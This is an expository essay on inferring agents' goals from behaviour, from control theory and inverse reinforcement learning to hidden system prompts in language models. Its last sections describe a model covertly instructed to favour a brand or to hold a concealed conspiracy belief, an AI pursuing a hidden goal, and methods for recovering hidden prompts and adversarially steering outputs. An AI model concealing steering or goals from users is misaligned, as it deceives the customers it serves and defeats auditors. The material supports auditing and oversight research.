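Powers acknowledges that control engineers already know how feedback hides an agent's properties. They also know ways to recover those properties. In the first row of the table, for example, a disturbance of 10 changes the action by −4.975 and the dot's height by about 0.04975. Dividing the change in action by the change in height gives −100, which is −G. An observer can therefore identify the gain if they can measure a movement of a twentieth of a millimetre.

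The observer also needs a disturbance from outside. If the computer does not disturb the dot and the person's hand trembles, each degree of tremble moves the dot 2 millimetres. Plotting the handle's angle against the dot's position then gives a slope of 1/f, which is also a property of the equipment.

*Reliability of System Identification Techniques to Assess Standing Balance in Healthy Elderly* reports using such methods on older people whose balance the researchers disturbed by rotating the surface they stood on. As the rotations grew from 0.02 to 0.04 radians, one measure of the body's sensitivity to them fell from 0.73 to 0.48, but the estimated properties of the controller formed by nerves and muscles did not change significantly. The method can thus estimate the controller separately from the response of the whole loop, which Powers's volunteers could not have done from the slope alone.

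Marken replies that this work measures how people turn errors into actions and takes for granted what they are trying to do. In *The Impact of Reference-Command Preview on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior* (2023), for example, the experimenters set the goal by telling people to keep one object on a screen level with another, which followed a different path in each of 40 trials. Powers points out that someone in such a task could choose to stay a fixed distance from the target, and the experimenter would record an error where the person saw none. This may not matter for designing aircraft controls, but anyone inferring motives needs to find the reference value first. The engineers' methods can then estimate how strongly the agent pursues it.

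### Weak reactions and slow ones

Powers's argument depends on the loop gain, Gf, being high. It is 200 in the first row of the table, and he estimated that it was at least 30 for most of his volunteers. Halving the gain from 30 to 15 would reduce the action by about 3%. But if the loop gain is 1, the agent cancels only half the disturbance, and halving the gain reduces the action by a third. A weakly controlling agent's response therefore reveals something about the agent.

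Delays make high gains harder to achieve. Suppose the person reacts to the dot, the dot moves, and the person reacts again. With a gain of 100 and a disturbance of 10, the person first turns the handle to −1,000 degrees, which sends the dot to −1,990 millimetres, and then turns the handle to 199,000 degrees. Powers replies that real actions build up gradually. If the handle moves only 1/201 of the way towards each new target, it goes straight to −4.975 degrees and stays there, so the formula still gives the correct final action.

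That reply covers disturbances that last long enough for the agent to settle. Kennaway notes that if his controller's actions take effect after a delay, it remains stable only while its gain is below about one divided by the delay, which is 5 per second for a delay of 0.2 seconds. With that delay, one controller might have a gain of 4 and another a gain of 2. If the disturbance rises and falls once every ten seconds, their actions are 1.01 and 0.99 times as large as the disturbance, so an observer can hardly tell them apart. If it rises and falls once every second, the figures are 1.44 and 0.45.

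Powers filtered his random disturbances to remove nearly everything faster than one cycle in five seconds, so he tested his volunteers under the conditions that best hide how an agent works. An observer should try faster disturbances to see this, and use slow ones to find the agent's reference value. Some actions are too fast to correct once they begin. Bell's example is a frog striking at a fly, where control can show only when the frog tries again after a miss.

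### How much behaviour is control?

The evidence for control theory is much narrower than the claims made for it. Powers believed it would start a scientific revolution in psychology and biology. Yin argues that organisms are collections of control systems, and Bell describes perceptual control theory, a version in which all behaviour has a goal. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* lists successful models of people tracking a cursor, running to catch a ball and choosing nurses' work schedules, but leaves open how such models could apply to the changes people go through in psychotherapy. In psychotherapy, the observer may not know what to disturb, or may have no acceptable way to disturb it.

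The test can reject the guess that an agent controls a particular variable, but not the broader claim that it controls something, because a defender of the theory can always propose another variable. Powers warned against assuming that every example of behaviour involves control. *Living Control Systems*, a review of honey bee behaviour, overstates the need for disturbance when it says that observers can identify a controlled variable only by disturbing it. An engineer can identify the variable a thermostat controls by opening it and tracing the wire from the temperature sensor to the switch, without changing the temperature.

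## Inferring a reward function from choices

Powers's test finds goals that consist of holding something steady. Other goals involve trade-offs over time, as when a chess player gives up a queen to win the game twenty moves later. Researchers often describe such a goal with a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent takes, and assume that the agent tries to maximise its total reward. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this process, searching for a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

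### From control rules to rewards

An early version of the problem comes from control theory. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked which performance measures make a given control rule optimal. He assumed a linear system with one input and a state that can be measured, and considered only performance measures that are quadratic in the state and input.

Suppose a householder adjusts a heater once an hour. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm, and u the change she makes, so that the next hour's error is x + u. She always corrects half the error, so u = −0.5x. Her rule is the best one if she wants to minimise the sum over all hours of 0.5x² for discomfort and u² for effort. To check this, suppose that the smallest possible sum from an hour with error x onwards is x². She should then choose u to minimise 0.5x² + u² + (x + u)². The minimum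 is at u = −0.5x, where the sum is x², as supposed. Using 5x² and 10u² instead would lead to the same rule, so we can infer from her behaviour only how much she minds discomfort compared with effort.

If she overcorrected, so that a room 2 degrees too warm was always 1 degree too cold an hour later, no costs of this kind would make her rule the best one. The record can therefore contradict Kalman's assumptions. An observer who allows every possible reward function loses this check, because a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good.

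Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the problem for agents in general. They described all the reward functions that make a given policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) optimal, and proposed choosing one under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build machines that could do a task well after watching an expert. They argued that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy.

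Inferring a reward function from choices is a question of identifiability rather than of the agent's current state, because the reward function never changes and, in the standard version of the problem, the observer can see the agent's situation at every step. A longer record gives the observer a better estimate of the policy. But even perfect knowledge of the policy does not determine the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) emphasise in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

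### Two reward functions for one agent

Suppose an agent is always in one of two places, A or B, and at each step it can stay where it is or move to the other. An observer sees that it always goes to B and stays there. The obvious explanation is that it gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends in B and 0 for each step that ends in A. Suppose also that it discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward two steps later counts for 0.81 times as much.

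We can get another explanation by giving each place a number called its potential, Φ, with Φ(A) = 10 and Φ(B) = 0, and adding 0.9Φ(next place) − Φ(current place) to the reward for each move. The new reward for moving from A to B, for example, is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9. The "total" columns in the table show the agent's total discounted reward if it makes the move once, then goes to B and stays there.

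| Move | First reward | First total | Second reward | Second total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | −9 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B to B | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Under the second reward function, an agent earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 by staying in B for ever. From A, moving to B gives a reward of −9, and staying there then adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the total is 0. Delaying the move by one step gives −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, which is worse. Moving from B to A earns 9, but the best total from A is 0, so the agent gets 9 instead of 10. Under both reward functions, going to B beats going to A by 1 from either place. If we measure Ng and Russell's margin by these differences, it therefore doesn't favour either function.

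The potentials never change the best policy because they change the value of every route from a given starting place by the same amount. An agent that arrives in A receives an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9. At the next step it loses 10, whether it leaves A or stays, and discounting reduces that loss to 9, so the two cancel. Only the deduction for the starting place has nothing to cancel it. Every route from A is therefore worth 10 less than before, and the value of every route from B is unchanged.

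In the first account of the agent's motives, it likes being in B. In the second, it gets a large reward for going from B to A and a large penalty for going back, and it stays in B only because it thinks ahead. Someone might reject the second account as contrived, or rule it out by requiring the reward to depend only on where the agent arrives. Either way, the reason for rejecting it comes from the observer, as with the two psychologists' descriptions of the rat.

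### Other discounts, deadlines and environments

The two agents behave differently if they care less about the future. The first agent goes to B whatever the discount factor, but the second does so only when the discount factor is above 0.8. Under the second reward function, going to A always gives 8 more immediate reward than going to B, but starting the next step in B is worth 10 more than starting it in A. With a discount factor of 0.9, that later advantage counts for 9, so the agent chooses B. With a discount factor of 0.5, it counts for only 5, so the agent goes to A and stays there.

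An experimenter could lower the effective discount from 0.9 to 0.5 by announcing that the game has a 4/9 chance of stopping after each step. A deadline would also work, because nothing comes after the last round, so the second agent takes the larger immediate reward and goes to A. Both tests assume that the agent doesn't care where it is when the game ends. A third reward function, identical to the second except for a penalty of 9 for finishing in A, would again lead to the same choices as the first.

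Cao and colleagues prove theorems about such tests for agents that make mistakes. These agents choose better actions more often than worse ones, and how much more often depends on how much better the actions are. With the first reward function and a typical amount of noise, such an agent might go to B 73% of the time. With the second reward function, it would also go to B 73% of the time at a discount of 0.9, but only about 5% of the time at 0.5.

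For a noisy agent, they give a formula for every reward function that fits the policy:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ × (expected v of the next state) + v(s)

Here f(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, π(a|s) is how often the agent chooses that action there, λ is the amount of noise, and γ is the discount. The function v gives the total future value of being in each state, and the observer can choose it freely. For the agent that goes to B 73% of the time, with λ = 1, setting v to 13.13 in both states gives the first reward function, and setting it to 3.13 in A and 13.13 in B gives the second. The reward function has four numbers, one for each move, but the policy gives only two independent percentages, so two numbers remain free.

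Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can determine the reward, apart from a constant added to every move, by also seeing the policy of a second agent with the same reward function but a sufficiently different discount or environment. The difference is sufficient if the two settings can't both be explained by changing the values of the states. Discounts of 0.9 and 0.5 differ enough here. In theory, so do 0.9 and 0.89, but an agent with a discount of 0.89 would go to B 71% of the time instead of 73%, and an observer would need about 2,000 choices to notice the difference.

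Changing the environment helps only if the observer also assumes something about rewards. Suppose the agent moves by pressing buttons, and the experimenter swaps the wires so that the left button leads to B and the right button to A. If the agent is rewarded for pressing a particular button in a particular place, which is how Cao and colleagues define rewards, the swap separates the two explanations. The first agent keeps pressing the right button and ends up in A, while the second switches to the left button. But if the agent is rewarded for moving from one particular place to another, both agents press whichever button leads to B. No rewiring can then separate the two explanations, because the potentials cancel in any environment with the same discount.

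An observer can also identify an agent's rewards when the agent has a known deadline. As Cao and colleagues describe it, Kim and others (2021) analysed noisy agents in environments without chance, over a fixed number of steps and with no reward for the final position. Cao and colleagues extend the result to environments with chance and to any known final reward. In an environment without chance, games of d + 1 steps are long enough to identify the rewards if the agent can stay where it starts and can reach every place within d steps. Two-step games would be enough for the agent with two places, though the observer would need to watch many of them.

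Some environments don't allow this. Suppose an agent must alternate between home and work, but can choose what to do in each. If its discount factor is 0.9, adding 9 to every reward at home and subtracting 10 from every reward at work would not change its behaviour. An observer could learn which activities it prefers at home, but not whether it prefers home to work.

An observer can also use outside knowledge in place of a second environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2026 result that the reward can be determined exactly if the observer knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Suppose the observer knows that going to A gives zero reward from either place. The choices alone could not reveal this, but it rules out the second reward function, which assigns −1 and 9 to those moves.

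All the tests that use a second setting assume that the agent wants the same things in both. This is reasonable for a chess program moved to a slower computer, but less so for a rat moved to a strange cage.

### Which ambiguities matter

An observer doesn't always need the exact reward function. An engineer who wants a robot to copy the agent in the same two places can use either reward function, because both lead to the same policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to the reward function would leave each kind of data the same, and which would leave the result of each use the same. The data are sufficient for a use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

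Multiplying every reward by 5 doesn't change what an optimal agent does. The scale of the rewards therefore makes no difference to an engineer who only wants the best policy, but it would matter to someone comparing how much two people want the same thing.

An observer can learn more by asking an agent to compare options than by watching it act. Suppose the agent could say whether it prefers a single move from A to B or one from B to A. With the first reward function it would prefer the move to B, which earns 1 instead of 0, while with the second it would prefer the move to A, which earns 9 instead of −9. Comparisons between complete histories that start in the same place wouldn't distinguish the two reward functions, because the potentials would cancel again.

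Occasional mistakes make comparisons more informative. Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals only which one they prefer. If people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, the frequency of the mistakes shows how close they are. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough noisy comparisons of short sequences determine the reward of every possible move, provided the noise has exactly the assumed form. They note that the result depends heavily on this assumption and that real people are rarely perfectly optimal or noisy in just the assumed way.

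A reward function that fits an agent's behaviour in one environment may not fit it in another. Suppose a button takes an agent to C or D with equal probability, and the agent behaves as if pressing it were worth 1 on average. The reward might be 1 for each outcome, or 0 for C and 2 for D, or −100 for C and 102 for D. The agent acts the same way in all three cases. If the button always led to D, pressing it would be worth 1, 2 or 102, depending on which reward function is correct.

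Even a slight change in the probabilities could matter. If the reward is 1 − x for C and 1 + x for D, and the button now leads to D 51% of the time, pressing it is worth 1 + 0.02x, which can be any number because x can be. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the probabilities have changed, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give the agent's actions any values.

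The result is less alarming if the observer can put a bound on the rewards. If every reward lies between −10 and 10, x is at most 9, so the new value of the button lies between 0.82 and 1.18. A small change in the environment then causes only a small uncertainty, though a large change could still cause a large one. The result also holds only if rewards can depend on the outcome of an action. If they depend only on the place and the button, the value of pressing it stays at 1.

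### A rational agent, its opposite and a habit

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into actions, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

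The agent that always goes to B may be rational and get a reward for being in B. It may instead be anti-rational, always doing whatever earns the least, and get a penalty for being in B. Or it may go to B from habit, in which case its reward function could be anything, because its rewards don't affect what it does.

Further experiments can't distinguish a rational agent with reward R from an anti-rational agent with reward −R. Even if the experimenter swaps the buttons, the policy that maximises total R also minimises total −R, so both agents behave the same way. This is true at any discount and in any environment. The swap would rule out a simple habit, such as always pressing the right button, but an observer who puts no limit on habits can propose one with a separate instruction for each situation, like the counter in Moore's machines.

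Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the policy. So someone who knows nothing about a person's planner can learn nothing about their rewards from their behaviour. If an assistant tried to help the person without this knowledge, then whatever it did, some reward function would fit everything the person had done and make the assistant's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

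### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The natural reply is that scientists would reject these silly alternatives by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour has a million characters. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour also reproduce it when the planner is applied to the reward, so together they can't be much shorter than a million characters. The habit explanation takes the same million characters plus a line saying that the reward is zero everywhere, so it is at most about a line longer than the simplest explanation. The same is true of a planner that looks only one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does.

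The anti-rational explanation, in which the agent minimises −R, is about as simple. A program that looks for the lowest total is about as short as one that looks for the highest, and changing the sign of a reward function takes only a few characters. Which version is shorter may depend on the programming language. Engineers often describe a controller as minimising a cost when they could just as well describe it as maximising a reward. The choice matters only when somebody acts on the description. If an assistant is told that the agent's reward is −R and tries to increase it, the agent gets the opposite of what it was working for.

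Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the silly ones, because it would have to specify each bias precisely. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of that effect for each good. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgements can change.

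This part of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. If the person's behaviour really does come from something like desires and biases, a sensible account may be very complex and still be the shortest way to reproduce the behaviour. It also tells us more than a list of the person's actions, but needn't be longer. For example, a program that computes a million digits of pi is much shorter than a printout of them, and it also shows which number they belong to.

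A similar argument would count against physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, but they could instead propose a law that lists everything that happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison is limited, though, because we can predict a person without dividing their behaviour into wants and mistakes. We need that division mainly if we want to help them. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up to the original argument, similarly distinguishes attributing preferences to people in order to predict them from doing so in order to satisfy them. Even if the sensible account were the shortest, its anti-rational counterpart would be only a few characters longer.

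### Assumptions about rationality

Every day, people judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they didn't learn by observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake. An observer who adopts one can rule out many explanations of an agent's behaviour.

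The most common assumption is that people are rational apart from random mistakes. This rules out the anti-rational agent, but it leads to errors when mistakes are systematic. If a driver takes the same wrong turning every evening, an observer would infer that the driver prefers the longer route. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that models particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, and infers them together with the person's preferences. This improves on assuming random mistakes only when the observer has listed the right biases.

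Another approach is to study the planner separately. An experimenter could pay people to solve puzzles, see what mistakes they make, and infer that they make similar ones elsewhere. This assumes that they want the money, and that they plan their lives the same way they solve puzzles. Both assumptions could be wrong, but the experimenter can look for evidence about them, for example by checking whether people work harder for higher pay.

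A definition of "goal" can also replace an assumption about how rational the agent is. If a goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour is organised to bring about, then being in B is the goal of both the rational and the anti-rational agent, and they differ only in how we write the reward. The disturbance test for control loops works this way, so it needs no estimate of the agent's rationality. But the definition fits some people badly. A smoker who has tried to give up ten times keeps going out to buy cigarettes, even in the rain, and most people would still believe him when he says he wants to stop.

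Access to an agent's internal states might distinguish planning from habit, because a planner has to represent and compare possible outcomes in some form, while an agent acting from habit need not. That access alone would not show whether a quantity the agent maximizes is good or bad for the agent.

### Predicting an agent somewhere new

An observer may be able to predict an agent's behaviour without fully knowing its internal states. Bellot and colleagues derive bounds for new environments, assuming that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise. Their observer is uncertain about the agent's beliefs, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning the observer is usually uncertain about the agent's rewards.

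They also assume that the agent chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best, and that it is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the results of every decision it could make in the original environment are correct. The observer has records of what happens after each decision in that environment.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Each patient has a blood-pressure reading, Z, of either 0 or 1. The AI now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which always sets Z to 1. In the original records, 40% of patients had Z = 1. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, and treatment 0 worked for half.

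The second drug changes nothing for that 40%, so the AI must believe that treatment 1 would help all of that group (0.4 of all patients) and treatment 0 would help half of it (0.2). Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond when Z is 1. The AI may believe that treatment 0 would help them all and treatment 1 none, or the reverse. Its estimate of treatment 1's advantage must therefore lie between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Because this range includes both positive and negative numbers, an observer can't predict which treatment the AI will choose.

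The main theorem of Bellot and colleagues generalises this calculation. When the agent has no further information about the individual case, the observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies:

E(Y | d, z)P(z | d) > E(Y | d*, z)P(z | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*)

Y is the result that the agent wants, on a scale from 0 to 1, and z is the value that the new environment imposes on Z. E(Y | d, z) is the average result recorded after decision d when Z equalled z, and P(z | d) is how often Z equalled z when the agent chose d. The left side is what the agent could expect from d if every unseen case turned out as badly as possible, and the right side is what it could expect from d* if every unseen case turned out as well as possible. With treatment 1 as d and treatment 0 as d*, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0.

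Suppose instead that 90% of the original patients had Z = 1, and that treatment 1 worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 40%. The left side is now 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46. Any grounded AI that wants patients to recover will choose treatment 1, whatever it believes about the remaining 10%. When the treatments don't affect Z, the observer can make such a prediction only if Z already had its new value in more than half of the original cases.

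Records from several environments can narrow the range. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, the theorem's guarantees disappear and the observer can't rule out any decision. Weaker assumptions widen the range. When Bellot and colleagues allow the AI's beliefs to differ slightly from the true probabilities, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55.

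A hidden goal also widens the bounds. Suppose the AI is maximising its own measure of health instead of the recorded one, and the observer knows only that a patient who is healthy by the recorded measure has at least a 90% chance of being healthy by the AI's. The lower limit falls to 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the limit falls to −1, the lowest value possible, and the past behaviour provides no information about the AI's choice. To use these bounds, an observer therefore needs independent evidence about the agent's goal.

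Some questions about intentions remain open even when the goal is known. Under one definition, an AI intends to be fair if it believes that its decision would have had the same result for a patient from a different social group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of the AI's behaviour is consistent with this belief. An observer therefore can't show from behaviour alone that the AI intended to be unfair in this sense, or even that it was close to fair.

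## A language model with a hidden system prompt

Suppose a shop uses a language model as an assistant on its website. The model's system prompt, the text that the company places ahead of anything the customer types, includes an instruction that customers can't see: "Recommend our own brand of laptop where you can." This instruction helps determine what the assistant does, so it is part of the assistant's motivational state in McFarland's sense. A customer who asks about opening hours will probably get the same answer with or without the instruction. A customer who asks about laptops may get a different answer, but an honest adviser might have recommended the same laptop.

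In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) ask whether a user can work out a language model's internal state from the text it produces. They treat the model as a dynamical system and argue that the user can do this when nothing is hidden, but usually can't when the model has a hidden prompt.

### The window and the "mental state"

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its context window holds a fixed number of them, c. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, picks one token, and adds it to the end of the window. The other tokens move along one place, and the oldest drops out. In symbols:

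x(t+1) = Ax(t) + bu(t)

y(t) = φ(x(t))

u(t) = π(y(t))

Here x is the window. A moves each token along one place, and b puts the new token at the end. The trained network φ turns the window into a list of scores, y, and the rule π uses those scores to pick a token, u. The model supplies u itself by feeding each token it writes back into its window, whereas in the heated room the observer supplied u.

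Liu and colleagues call x the state, and point out that it is only a copy of the text. They reserve "mental state" for the activations the network computes as it processes the window. They call the scores the output, but someone using a chat assistant normally sees only the chosen tokens, so here "output" means those tokens.

The network recomputes the mental state from the context window each time, so anyone with the window and a copy of the network can compute it too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes language models as functions without memory, which can use information from an earlier call only if the new prompt includes it.

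### Recovering the window

Suppose a model's window holds four words, each one token. The window starts with "The cat sat on", and the model continues with "the mat and slept".

| Words written | Window |
|---|---|
| 0 | The cat sat on |
| 1 | cat sat on the |
| 2 | sat on the mat |
| 3 | on the mat and |
| 4 | the mat and slept |

An observer who never saw the prompt knows the last word in the window after one step, the last two after two steps, and the whole window after four. Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues generalises this to a window of any length c. The proof is that after t steps, the last t places hold the t tokens the model has just written, so after c steps the observer has read everything in the window.

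The observer may still not know how the text began. If the prompt "A dog lay on" would have led to the same four words, the observer cannot tell from the record whether the prompt was that or "The cat sat on". Liu and colleagues call a model observable if the user can recover its starting state, and reconstructible if the user can recover its current one. As with Moore's toy dog, the current state is easier to find. It is enough to predict the model's next word, but explaining why the model wrote about a mat requires the starting state.

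A user who typed the whole prompt already knows the model's starting state. Liu and colleagues call language models observable when the full context is visible like this, which is true almost by definition because the model's only changing memory is text the user has read. The theorem is still useful because it shows what a designer would have to change to give the model a hidden state.

### A token that stays in place

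The proof relies on old tokens dropping out of the window, but a company can keep its system prompt in the window for the whole conversation. Liu and colleagues model this by adding a place at the front of the window that new tokens never overwrite. A user could read the model's replies for ever without seeing what that place contains, unless the model repeated it.

The user can try to infer the hidden prompt from its effect on the replies. But when the model picks a token, most of the information in the scores is lost. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the", only two tokens have a real chance:

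| Hidden prompt | Score for "mat" | Score for "rug" | Highest-scoring token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | mat |
| B | 2.1 | 2.0 | mat |

If the model always picks the token with the highest score, the user sees "mat" in both cases, even though the mental states differ. If the rest of the reply also matches, the user can't use this question to tell the two hidden prompts apart.

### How many hidden prompts give the same reply

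Liu and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and Meta's LLaMA-2-7B (2023). Both models always picked the highest-scoring token. The researchers used sentences from film reviews as user prompts. They varied the hidden part of the model, read up to 100 tokens of each reply, and looked for the largest group of hidden settings that gave the same text.

They tried four kinds of hidden prompt or memory:

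- A text prompt is a single token that stays the same throughout.
- A non-text prompt also stays the same, but needn't correspond to any token. The network represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and the experimenters averaged the vectors of ten random tokens.
- A one-step memory changes as the model writes. At each step it stores a blend of the m tokens that scored highest. The user knows what the memory contains at the start but not the value of m, which is between 1 and 20.
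- A long memory works the same way, but mixes each new blend with a fading average of all the earlier ones.

| Hidden part | Largest group, GPT-2 | Largest group, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 35% | 20% |
| Non-text prompt | 70% | 15% |
| One-step memory | about 80% | about 30% |

The long memory was not observable either, though Liu and colleagues don't give a percentage for it. In nearly every case, different hidden prompts produced different sequences of mental states inside the model, but the difference disappeared when the model chose its tokens.

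With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more possible nine-token replies than ways to choose ten tokens to average, so in principle every non-text prompt could produce a different reply within nine tokens. But in GPT-2, up to 70% of these prompts still gave the same reply after 100 tokens, so short replies were not the main obstacle.

These percentages describe only the largest group, so they don't measure how well a user could guess the hidden token. For the text prompt, the experimenters tried 100 hidden tokens, and up to 35 gave the same reply. Suppose each token was equally likely and the user knew which reply to expect from each. If the other 65 tokens all gave different replies, the user could identify the hidden token 66% of the time. If they fell into two groups of 35 and 30, the user would be right only 3% of the time.

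A user can also start again and ask a different question, as Moore's observer could with a second dog. If each question left 35% of the possibilities and the questions worked independently, five questions would reduce 100 possible hidden tokens to fewer than one on average, so in practice only the right one would remain. Real questions probably don't work independently, because a hidden token that barely affects one reply may barely affect the next. The experiment measured only one question at a time.

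### Finding a better question

Some user prompts reveal more about the hidden prompt than others. Liu and colleagues used an optimisation program to search for a user prompt that would make GPT-2's replies differ as much as possible across 1,000 hidden tokens. With the best prompt, the largest group of tokens that produced identical replies was about 1% of the total, or roughly ten tokens. This prompt did much better than ones they had written by hand, such as "Print the first token:". It also did better than the handwritten prompts on non-text prompts, but not on the two kinds of memory.

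Even this prompt didn't always identify the hidden token, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better one could. An ordinary user would struggle to copy the method, because the search requires the model's weights and the prompt it found is a vector, which can't be typed into a chat box.

Liu and colleagues show that a hidden prompt can change the later part of a reply without changing the beginning, so an observer who stops reading early may miss the prompt's effect.

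### When a model picks at random

Chat assistants often pick tokens at random, choosing higher-scoring tokens more often. This makes each reply less predictable, but it can help a user infer the hidden prompt from many replies. Under the usual rule for turning scores into probabilities, the model in the earlier example produces "mat" about 73% of the time with hidden prompt A and about 52% with hidden prompt B. A hundred replies would usually be enough to tell the prompts apart. If the model always picked the highest-scoring token, it would produce "mat" with both prompts, and no number of replies would distinguish them. Similarly, an agent's occasional mistakes helped an observer infer its rewards.

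In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) use this kind of evidence to detect when a company has changed a hidden prompt. They ask a model the same questions several times, then repeat the questions later. A program converts each reply into a vector that represents its content, and they compare the average vectors from the two occasions. To see whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the replies to each question between the two occasions many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, they conclude that the prompt has changed.

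In one test, some of the new prompts told the model to take the view of a particular religion. In another, the prompts told it to believe a conspiracy theory but not to mention the belief openly. The questions in that test were about politics in general. Kröger and Barkett tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on 100 pairs of prompts for each topic, including some pairs with no change. The method was right for at least 95 pairs on religion and at least 98 on conspiracies. It was also right in all 50 cases in a test based on the real system prompt of Grok 4, xAI's model.

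The method detects a change but doesn't recover the prompt. It needs replies from before the change, so it wouldn't help a customer if the shop's assistant had favoured the shop's laptops from its first day. It also wouldn't distinguish a new prompt from newly trained weights. Kröger and Barkett note that other researchers have developed ways to reconstruct hidden prompts from a model's replies. Someone who can ask many questions may therefore be able to recover a prompt that is unobservable from one reply.

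### Recovering the prompt from the activations

An auditor who can read a model's activations has a much easier job. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, no two texts produce the same activations in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They found no two texts with the same activations in billions of comparisons on six models. They also present an efficient method for recovering the exact text from the activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the conditions hold for GPT-2, so only one text could have produced a given set of activations, and the remaining difficulty is computing that text.

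An auditor with the activations could therefore recover a hidden text prompt. It would be easier for the company to hand over the prompt, but the auditor could use the activations to check that it was the real one. The proof covers only prompts made of tokens, so it doesn't guarantee that an auditor could recover a non-text prompt.

The result also affects the easier task of finding a text with the same meaning as the prompt, which Liu and colleagues suggest may be all a user needs. They define two texts as having the same meaning if they produce the same mental state. If no two texts produce the same activations, only the prompt itself meets this definition. A useful definition would have to allow for small differences in activations.

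### What the company can steer

The hidden prompt's place in Kalman's four-part partition depends on whose inputs and records we consider. The customer can't set it and often can't recover it, so for the customer it is like the rat's urge to build a nest. The company can set it and read it. If we combine the company's inputs with the customer's records, the prompt is controllable but unobservable, like the rat's urge to hoard. Liu and colleagues describe this combination when they say the provider can control the hidden states that the user can't observe. They add that this control doesn't mean the provider can produce any mental state it likes.

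Kalman's partition applies to linear systems, but with a language model a different question may reveal what the first one didn't. The shop's instruction has no visible effect when customers ask about opening hours, but it would be useless to the shop if it never affected an answer about laptops. A customer who suspects such an instruction can test for it by asking about laptops many times, including cases where another brand is clearly better.

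### Steering a model with prompts

Users have some control over a model too. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how easily a short prompt could determine the next token of Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens that, when put in front of a passage, would make a chosen target the model's most likely next token.

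The search succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens to which the model already gave the highest probability. For targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. A few of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four or fewer extra tokens. These success rates are minimums, because the search can fail even when a working prompt exists.

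Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on how far extra tokens can steer one self-attention layer, the part of a transformer where tokens affect one another. The fixed passage pulls the layer's output away from the target by some amount, and k extra tokens can cancel at most kγ of that pull, where γ depends on the passage and the layer's weights. If the pull is 3 and γ is 0.5, fewer than six extra tokens can't produce the target, and six or more may not be enough either.

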